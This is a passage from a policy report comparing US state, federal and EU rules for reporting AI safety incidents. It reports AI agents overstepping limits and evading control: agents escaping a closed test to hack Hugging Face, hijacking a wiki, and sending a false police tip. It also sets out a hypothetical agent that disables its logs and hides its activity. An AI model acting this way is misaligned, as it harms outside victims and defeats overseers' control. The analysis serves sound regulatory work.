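| Periodic duties | Internal-use risk summaries every three months, yearly framework review | The same, plus a disclosure statement at least every two years | The same as California, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly outside audit |
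| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described a 72-hour reporting limit that ran only from the developer's determination that an incident had occurred. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), added a second starting point, when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and a summary by IRMI, an insurance publisher, confirms that both starting points apply. In 2021, by contrast, bank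 regulators had changed their trigger from belief to determination after the industry objected.

The New York provision joins the two starting points with "or" and doesn't say which one governs if they differ. A developer could argue that it may use the later one, but a court would probably choose the earlier. The facts nearly always come before the determination, so allowing the later one would make the second starting point almost pointless. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) avoids the problem by using reasonable belief as the only starting point.

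The deadlines can be far apart, as in this hypothetical case. On Monday 1 February 2027, a monitoring program at a large developer flags an agent that has been switching off its own activity logs. By Wednesday 3 February, engineers have records showing that the agent hid what it was doing from them and could have done enormous damage. On Friday 12 February, the company's safety committee formally concludes that the episode was a critical safety incident.

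Illinois's deadline is Saturday 6 February. New York's is the same day if it runs from the reasonable belief, and Monday 15 February if it runs from the determination. California's is 18 February if the company "discovered" the incident when the engineers had the facts, or 27 February if it can argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when the committee recognised one. A company covered by all three laws will have to meet the Illinois deadline, so California's 15 days will matter mostly to developers that the other two states' laws don't cover. The RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which should include any widely sold model.

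The two newer laws also give regulators more control over the periodic duties, because a developer needs the regulator's agreement to replace the three-monthly schedule. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's new office can also write rules, including ones that require additional reports, while California's agency has no comparable power. New York could therefore require more information about a new kind of incident without passing another law.

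Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, give it access to unredacted documents, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers the part of the act on frameworks, release reports and quarterly summaries, but not the part on incident reports. An auditor would therefore check whether the developer followed its own procedures for identifying incidents, which the framework must describe, but would have no express duty to look for incidents the developer failed to report.

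The penalty and disclosure-statement entries for Illinois come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. New York's penalties, like California's, apply only to large developers. New York dropped the whistleblower protections that were in its original act, while California and Illinois have provisions for employee reports.

### Why the Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold

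After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already concluded in July, based on the act's definition, that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

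Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. The duty would not have applied to a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but we assume that both used more.

The first limb does not apply because nobody was hurt. It also covers only access to a frontier model's weights, and the agents were trying to get the answers to a test.

The second limb, harm from a catastrophic risk, is closer to being met than it looks. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and both are on the act's list of dangerous conduct. But the attack came nowhere near causing 50 serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The act defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the possible harm, so an attack that turns out small hasn't realised that risk. It would be a strained reading to say that the risk "materialised" as soon as an autonomous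 cyberattack took place, whatever its size.

The third limb requires a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The act doesn't define loss of control, but that doesn't matter here because there was no injury.

That leaves the fourth limb, on deception, where three elements are open to argument. The first is whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have, since they got past restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. On another view, the agents used every available means to complete a task and hid nothing. In August, OpenAI said that agents had exchanged messages through an internal software store. This slightly strengthens the case for deception, but messages that staff could find and delete aren't clearly deceptive.

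The second element is whether the behaviour occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents were in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment, not to see whether they would attack another company. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met.

The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. An agent that can break out of a closed test and into another company is more dangerous than one that can't. But nearly every improvement in a model's abilities increases the potential for harm, so "materially" must exclude some increases. Arnold and Llerena see a large gap between this incident, with its limited monetary harm, and the mass casualties in the act's definition.

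The limb applies only if all three elements are met, so it is narrower than any one of them. Suppose a lawyer thinks that each element is 60% likely to be met and that the three are independent. The chance that all three are met is about 22%, so the lawyer can honestly advise that the company probably has no duty to report, even though each element is probably met. A developer deciding for itself could reach the same conclusion in good faith.

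The state's conclusion is therefore defensible. But this criterion is a poor trigger for reporting, because a regulator can rarely judge deception or increased risk without the facts an incident report would supply. Arnold and Llerena make this objection and suggest several broader triggers.

The public lost little in this incident because OpenAI's own report of 26 August contained far more than SB 53's four-item form would have. Arnold and Llerena list questions the form would leave open, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and whether there had been earlier incidents of the same kind. OpenAI later disclosed that there had been.

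The Medicare breach is a stronger argument for a wider definition, since OpenAI knew of it for at least 29 days while nobody outside the company did. It does not meet the first three limbs because it involved no injury or catastrophic damage. It is also a poor fit for the fourth, which covers only deception "against the frontier developer", because the model got around the defences of an Australian agency. The false tip to the Philadelphia police has the same problem, since the limb excludes lies told only to outsiders, however serious.

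Another part of SB 53 may fit the Hugging Face incident better. A large developer's framework must describe how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. Failing to follow the framework is a violation, with the same $1 million penalty limit. California's Attorney General could ask whether OpenAI followed its own published procedures when agents reached the internet in May and the company let the evaluation continue. Developers write their own frameworks, and the inquiry would depend on what OpenAI had promised in its framework, not on whether anyone was hurt or the agents were deceptive.

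### Attempts to widen the law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as saying the framework should "be amended to expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) ties the request to the Hugging Face incident.

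Chen's article appeared on 22 August, and California's legislature could not pass ordinary bills after 31 August that year, so quick action was unlikely. No amendment is known to have followed.

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and later signed Wiener's narrower SB 53 in its place. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead.

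SB 1047 would have had a better trigger, but perhaps not a good enough one. It would have given developers 72 hours to report, and its definition of an incident included a model autonomously doing something no user had asked for. That describes the Hugging Face attack, with no need to argue about deception. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, which is close to the element that causes the most trouble under SB 53, so one element would still have been in doubt, instead of three.

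*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It says that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and that how to sort incident reports is one of the early choices that will shape the system. That choice will matter more if the state widens the reporting trigger, because the Office of Emergency Services will then receive many more reports of events in which nobody was hurt.

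### The White House demand

On 9 October 2026, Axios published a statement in which the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told AI companies to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. Aydogan reports that Anthropic had told the State Department about its model's visa applications only the day before, a date that the earlier table of incidents lists as unknown.

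The task force's demand was far broader than SB 53. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, the task force told companies to report any instance of rogue behaviour and remedy it immediately, even if nobody had been hurt. Its leaders also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

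The statement calls disclosure an obligation, but it has little legal force by itself, because a government body needs authority from Congress to make private companies hand over information. The 2024 proposal on training runs, for example, relied on the Defense Production Act. The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. According to a White House account that Stan cites, it discussed no new laws or rules.

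Companies may comply anyway. Their chief executives signed an accord in September with President Trump, who has called it "morally binding". One of the task force's leaders, Emil Michael, is a defence undersecretary, and a developer that wants defence contracts has reason to keep him informed. Such pressure works best on companies that already deal with the government, and it leaves them unable to know whether they have reported enough, or soon enough.

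Michael is also in charge of building the system developers will use to report. According to Stan, it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of making a model ignore its safeguards) and other problems. No deadline, form or list of events for it is known. The charter adopted on 15 October gave the task force 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology, so the details may come by then.

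On 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four central goals of the accord, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Companies that meet this deadline will have auditors a year before Illinois starts to require them. But the accord is nonbinding, and an auditor hired under it has only the access the company chooses to give.

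The task force may also be trying to reduce the legal risk of reporting. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site and therefore weak evidence, says that the task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. That would favour learning from failures over punishing them, two aims that Wei and Heim found to conflict in other industries. Federal agencies can promise not to use a report against a company, but that promise would not bind a state attorney general or stop a victim from suing.

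### The federal definition of a control incident

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA issued guidance for agencies and companies on AI control incidents. It defines a control incident as a significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that breaches limits set by its operator. The guidance also defines near misses, so it covers events that did no harm.

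This definition omits the requirements that kept the Hugging Face incident outside SB 53: injury, deception by the agent, or a demonstrated increase in catastrophic risk. The incident would easily qualify, because OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay in a closed environment and attacked another company without instructions to do so.

Google's Gemini test is harder to classify, because the testers had told the model to attack a target and Google could say that the model was following instructions. A definition that depends on uninstructed action may miss incidents caused by bad instructions, which can harm outsiders just as much as incidents caused by an agent that acts against its instructions.

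The word "significant" also leaves room for judgement. One false tip on a public web form is arguably trivial, and so is each of 20 incomplete visa applications on its own. If a company can assess each action separately, it may never reach the threshold. The SEC's cyberattack rule avoids this problem by treating a series of related occurrences as one incident.

Federal guidance does not bind developers, but state law could give it some force. All three state laws let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. The document must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Once a developer declares that it will follow a designated document, failing to do so violates the state act. Breaching a federal standard that has no penalty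 of its own could then bring a state penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

California and New York may designate a federal document, and Illinois's law says its agency shall designate at least one. New York also requires a developer that uses this option to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. The October guidance would qualify only if it goes beyond a definition and sets reporting standards that match the state's, including on timing. The option mainly helps developers, who could write one report instead of three, but they would have no reason to choose it if the federal standard were much stricter.

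### Bills in Congress and pre-emption

As of September 2026, federal law did not generally require developers to report dangerous AI behaviour when they discovered it, as Merken and Scarcella explain. General laws cover some cases. Every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data a breach has exposed, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that conceals known dangers while advertising its safety. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone if there has been no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

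A bill before Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". A duty to report attempts would cover near misses. OpenAI would have had to report its agents' escape to the internet in May if the bill had been law and the escape had counted as an attempt to evade oversight.

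Senators are also considering a "duty of care" that would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their systems from causing harm. One version would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence of those steps. Unlike with an incident report, the government would have to ask for this evidence. It could do so before any incident, but it would need another source of information to know which company to question and about what.

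The two proposals would therefore work better together. Reports of attempted evasion would show the Commerce Secretary where to look, and the power to demand evidence would let the government go beyond the developer's account. The evaluators Amodei wants inside the companies would add a source of information that doesn't depend on the developer's decision to report.

Federal law could also remove the state duties. According to Cooley, the White House was urging Congress in March 2026 to pre-empt (override) state AI laws, which stay in force until Congress or the courts act. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it.

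The effect would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. If Congress passed a duty with a broad trigger and a short deadline, developers would owe one report to an agency with more expertise than a state emergency office, and the government would learn of more incidents than it does now. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating a federal duty, a developer could discover a critical safety incident that had already killed people and have no AI-specific duty to report it to any government, though general laws would still apply to some such cases.

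For now, the state laws have the practical advantage of already existing. Congress can also learn from them where a trigger can go wrong, with little burden on anyone. But three states copying one definition is a weak experiment, since each will learn much the same thing.

### What is known of the reports so far

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report incidents, and where large developers submit their three-monthly summaries. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page that links to the portal, gives no figures, and no count of either kind of report is known to be public. A large developer that has kept to the standard schedule since January 2026 should have sent about three summaries by December.

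Beginning on 1 January 2027, California's office must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incident reports it has reviewed. New York's first such report is due a year later and Illinois's by January 2029. Because so few developers are above the threshold, anonymising the information will do little to hide their identities. If California reports a single incident, there will be perhaps half a dozen companies it could involve, and the press will probably have already named the right one.

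California's report may well show zero critical safety incidents, because so few events meet the definition. That figure would be hard to interpret. It could, for example, cover the year in which agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website.

The three-monthly summaries will remain harder to see. California's yearly report only has to cover incidents. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause allowing this does not mention the summaries. Another clause limits access to staff with a specific need to know. Illinois's law has similar provisions. New York's law explicitly lets its office share the summaries with other government bodies.

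Confidentiality makes sense here because a summary might describe how an unreleased model could help someone carry out an attack. But a summary that stays inside a state emergency office helps only if someone there understands it and has the power to act. Arnold and Llerena object to these limits on sharing because the federal government is more likely to have the staff and authority to handle a national security threat.

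## Serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the European Commission's AI Office, although California concluded that its own law did not require a report. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also report to national authorities.

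Article 55 covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, the same models that require a notice under Article 52. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
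- serious harm to property or the environment.

Indirect harm counts, so a model's wrong answer could qualify if it led a doctor to prescribe a dangerous dose. The definition is wider than California's in most respects, since it doesn't require deception, a loss of control or a catastrophe. But it covers only harms that have already happened, so a near miss can't qualify.

Article 55 doesn't define "undue delay" in days. The Act's fixed deadlines are in Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance explains how to apply Article 73 but expressly excludes Article 55.

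### The Act, the guidelines and the Code

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, according to Fischer and Presta. The guidelines show how the Commission will read the Act, but only the Act is binding, and a court could read it differently.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out one way to comply with Article 55. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Act lets developers rely on the Code to show compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard.

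The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. A developer that hasn't signed has the same duty under Article 55 but, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, must demonstrate compliance by other means. It also faces the same fines, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

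A non-signatory has more room to dispute whether and when it must report. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cyberattack. A non-signatory that took three weeks could argue that the delay was not undue, though the AI Office would probably judge the delay against the Code's five days. It could also argue that it owed no report at all, because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks.

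### The Code's deadlines

The time allowed for the first report depends on the harm that the model's involvement led to.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

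The Code's limits of two, ten and fifteen days match those in Article 73, and the Code adds a five-day limit. The deadline for reporting a death is longer than for a cyberattack, presumably because an attack may still be under way and a warning can protect others.

The period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The developer gets no extra time to decide whether the incident was serious, unlike a listed company deciding whether a cyberattack is material. The Code allows later reports only in "exceptional circumstances".

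The developer must send an interim report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, one report can cover them all, but it must meet the deadline for the first incident.

The Code is also meant to shorten the detection delay. Signatories must review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs that their models were involved in an incident. They must also tell users and other companies how to report one. The three US state laws don't list sources that a developer must check.

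### Reports due on a date or at release

The Code's other reports go to the AI Office whether or not anything has gone wrong.

| Document | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Ready within four weeks of the Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before release, then sent to the AI Office within five business days |
| Review of the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
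| Model report | By the model's release |
| Updated model report | At least every six months for the developer's most capable models on the market |

A model report explains why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable, gives the test results, and describes the safeguards. It must also outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so. This would give regulators some advance notice of new models. The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay.

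The six-monthly update isn't due if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the developer can show that the model is as safe as one already judged safe. The Code doesn't require a developer that relies on one of these exceptions to confirm on the due date that the exception applies.

The AI Office learns of near misses mainly through developers' model reports. A developer must update its model report within a reasonable time, with no fixed deadline, if a near miss involving the model "or a similar model" undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable. The escape of OpenAI's agents to the internet in May 2026 may have required such an update for a similar model already on sale, even if the agents were running on an unreleased one.

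### Whether the harm was serious enough

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Constantin. Fischer and Presta say the incident arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required a report of this incident but may not require one for future incidents.

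Harm to property is the most obviously debatable category. Under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, the assessment depends on how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). By that test the harm looks limited, since Hugging Face kept its files and could replace stolen credentials. The guidance doesn't apply to Article 55, but that article uses the same definition of a serious incident.

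Whether the fundamental-rights category applies depends on what the agents copied. EU data protection law protects a fundamental right, so a leak of customers' personal data could make the incident serious. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer or partner data, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). A developer may have to decide whether to report before anyone knows if such data was exposed.

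The question is much easier to answer for OpenAI, because the Code's five-day deadline expressly covers cyberattacks. OpenAI could argue that the Code only sets deadlines for incidents that the Act already defines as serious, but then few cyberattacks would fall under the five-day deadline, and it would be odd for the Code to include a deadline that hardly ever applied. The Commission's guidelines also support this reading, so OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk if it had not reported.

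The case for reporting is weaker when an agent misbehaves without doing measurable harm. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages there, mostly to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the Code sets no obvious deadline for such a case. OpenAI filed a report anyway, but the Commission would not disclose when. OpenAI confirmed the incident publicly only on 5 September, after outside researchers discovered it.

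OpenAI didn't file a formal report on another security incident, named after the software library RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, so two developers can treat the same event differently in good faith.

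### Whether the duty covers an unreleased model

OpenAI has said that the main model behind the intrusion was an internal research model that it never released. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The privacy professionals' association IAPP adds, in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, likewise reads Article 55's reporting duty as depending on market access.

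The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. OpenAI could answer that it had set up a closed test and didn't want the agents to leave it. The Act's drafters probably had planned trials in mind, so its wording doesn't clearly cover a test that reaches real-world systems by accident. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves its controlled environment.

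The Commission made a different argument to MLex, that internal use of a model, including testing like OpenAI's, might count as placing it on the market. It said it would assess each incident separately. The Act's preamble partly supports this view, because it excludes purely internal use only where that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that assessing incidents case by case doesn't give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption does cover such incidents.

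The easiest argument that OpenAI had to report the incident despite the exemption relies on the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption covers only testing before release, so it wouldn't apply to Sol if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU. Under the Code, it is enough that a model's involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly, even if another model contributed more. OpenAI would then have had to report the incident because of Sol, and a proper account would have had to describe the research model too.

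This argument wouldn't help if an unreleased model acted alone. That is likely to happen again, because developers test their strongest models before release. The Code's signatories have promised to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so the Commission would still have to show that the Act applied.

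### The Commission's inquiry

OpenAI may have told the Commission before it told the public. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a copy of a press report and therefore weak evidence, cites a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before going public. That would put OpenAI's notice no later than 21 July. The notice would have met the five-day limit if OpenAI first connected its models to the intrusion after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, but may have been late if it made the connection earlier. OpenAI has not published the date it made the connection.

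Anthropic had a similar incident, in which one of its models gained access to three outside organisations during testing. According to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, but she didn't name the companies.

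Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Fischer and Presta described this as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January.

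Those proceedings may concern risk assessment rather than late reporting. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 also requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. Because of that wording, the Commission has a stronger argument against the research exemption for this duty than for incident reporting, though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers testing at all.

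The formal requests also expose the companies to Commission fines if they supply incomplete information. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines on 2 August, after the Hugging Face incident, so a company could contest a fine for anything it did in July. That objection wouldn't apply to an incomplete answer given in October.

### One incident from first notice to final report

Suppose a developer has signed the Code and sells a model in the EU. On Monday 1 March 2027, an agent running on that model breaks into a Dutch web-hosting company.

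| Date | Event or report due | Contents of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The agent breaks in | None |
| 8 March | The developer learns that its model was involved | None |
| 13 March | First report | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model, evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and any advice for the authorities |
| 10 April | Interim report | Corrections, plus what the developer knows about the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs |
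| 8 May | Interim report | Further corrections, plus any connected pattern, such as earlier near misses |
| 20 May | The incident is resolved | None |
| 19 July | Final report | Everything above, complete |

On 13 March the developer may not know how the agent got past its safeguards or which customers' data it copied. It can still file on time because, under the Code, signatories give information "to the best of their knowledge" and record what is missing. The AI Office learns of the break-in 12 days after it happened, but may have to wait 140 days for the full explanation.

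The Code requires reports to the AI Office and national authorities but not to the hosting company that was broken into. The company may therefore learn of the break-in only if the developer or an authority tells it, or if another law requires notice.

The deadlines are harder to apply if the harm turns out to be worse than it first appeared. Suppose the developer learns on 11 March that the agent had also permanently disabled a power company's control system. The limit for critical infrastructure is two days from when the developer became aware of its model's involvement "in the incident". Read literally, this rule made the report due on 10 March, the day before the developer knew about the power company. The exception for exceptional circumstances should excuse the delay, but the Code would be clearer if a shorter deadline started when the developer learned of the more serious harm.

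### What staged reports solve and cost

With staged reports, a developer can no longer excuse late notice by saying it had to finish investigating first, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach. A five-day limit would have required a first report by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia.

The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, notes that filing a report does not amount to admitting wrongdoing, though developers may fear that an early report will look like a confession or that its mistakes will count against them. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so an early error does less damage than one in a public Form 8-K. The Commission still expects reports to be precise about remedies, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier said of the wiki case that incident reports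 are "not just a tick-box".

The main burden on the developer is that the first report is due while its engineers are still trying to stop the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at that stage, with a thorough report after the incident is over or when officials ask for one. They also think events like the Hugging Face intrusion may allow a more relaxed timetable, with rapid reports only for the most severe incidents. The Code's first report covers seven subjects, which is a lot for a team to write up during an emergency, even if some answers are "unknown". A shorter first notice naming the model, the victim and any continuing danger would give the AI Office most of what it could act on in the first week.

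The AI Office also has to read these reports, and an incident that takes six months to resolve produces about eight: the first, six interim ones and the final one. The unit that enforces these rules had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to The Next Web. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and they supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

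If the Commission counts misbehaviour without harm as a serious incident, reports could increase much faster than staff. The Code already lets a developer combine similar incidents in one report, which would help with an agent that makes many small intrusions. For incidents that do no harm, the AI Office could go further and ask for a single notice, requesting more detail only if it has questions.

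## Which AI developments call for immediate notice

A small office, such as the 36-person one that enforces the EU's rules, has to decide which reports it needs within hours and which can wait. Listed companies, banks, device makers and AI developers have all had trouble with reporting duties, and their experience suggests four tests: speed, usefulness, clarity and volume.

A development calls for immediate notice if it can lead to harm before the next routine report arrives. If a quarterly report is due 15 days after the quarter ends, the regulator learns of an event between 15 and 106 days after it happens, and about 60 days after on average. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers less than eight weeks after their first contact with the internet.

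Early notice is of little use unless the recipient can act on it. When a bank phones its regulator about a ransomware attack, the regulator can ask other banks whether they run the affected software. But the FDA received reports about surgical staplers for two decades before it proposed stricter regulation, and faster reports might not have made it act sooner.

A clear trigger leaves a firm little room to argue that it doesn't apply. Wei and Heim describe two that failed. When a US road safety agency left it unclear which defect documents car makers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the fault the agency had identified. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then didn't report thefts in which the hackers had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this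 gap saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

Volume is the number of reports a trigger would produce. The clearest triggers tend to be broad, so they tend to produce more reports. For example, "any uninstructed action by an agent" leaves little room for legal dispute, but a large developer might see thousands of such actions a day.

### The nuclear regulator's graded notices

US nuclear regulation handles this conflict by setting different deadlines for different events. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires immediate notice because it may have to act at once to protect the public, or may need accurate information to respond to heightened public concern. The rule, eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, sorts events into tiers.

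| Time allowed | Examples |
|---|---|
| One hour | The operator declares an emergency, or departs from the plant's operating limits to deal with one |
| Four hours | The limits force the operator to begin a shutdown; the operator plans a news release, or tells another government agency, about a health or safety event |
| Eight hours | The plant's safety barriers are in a seriously degraded state; a fault could have stopped a safety system from working; a contaminated person goes to an outside hospital |
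| 60 days | A written report on many of these events, with causes and corrections |

The early notices can be brief because the written explanation comes later. While the event lasts, the operator must also report immediately if conditions get worse, and must report any plant behaviour it doesn't understand. An AI developer would also see much behaviour it couldn't explain in the first days of an incident.

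Two exceptions in the rule would work well for AI. Operators don't have to report when a safety system starts up as part of a planned test. A similar exception would spare AI developers from reporting every test designed to make a model misbehave, but it wouldn't have covered Google's Gemini test, because the plan didn't include breaking into three real companies. Operators also don't have to report the failure of a single component if a backup in the same system could have done its job. A similar exception for AI would cover cases in which one monitor missed an agent's action and a second one blocked it.

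The four-hour trigger for planned news releases is the easiest to copy. When Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip, it already planned to publish two days later. Under a similar rule, it would have had to notify an AI regulator the same day, with no debate about whether the tip was serious.

Nuclear operators must also report events they discover late, as long as the event happened within the previous three years. Under the text of the rule, most deadlines start from the event itself. That works for a control room where staff watch the instruments day and night, but a developer searching billions of past runs couldn't meet such a deadline, so deadlines for AI have to start from discovery.

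The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has shortened this list over time. In 1983, its *Immediate Notification Requirements of Significant Events At Operating Nuclear Power Reactors* limited early reports to matters useful to the commission's own work, after experience with an earlier version. In 2000, its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* removed more events of little or no safety significance. The details may change again, since the commission has proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

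A regulator approves a reactor's operating limits as part of its licence, but AI developers mostly set their own limits. An AI rule therefore has to list the reportable events itself.

### Stolen weights and harmful agents

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can take the copy back. No reporting deadline would stop the copying, because a two-terabyte file takes only about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second. After a theft is reported, though, intelligence agencies can look for the thief, and other developers can check whether they have the same weakness. Thefts should also be rare, and whether files left the company is a question of fact.

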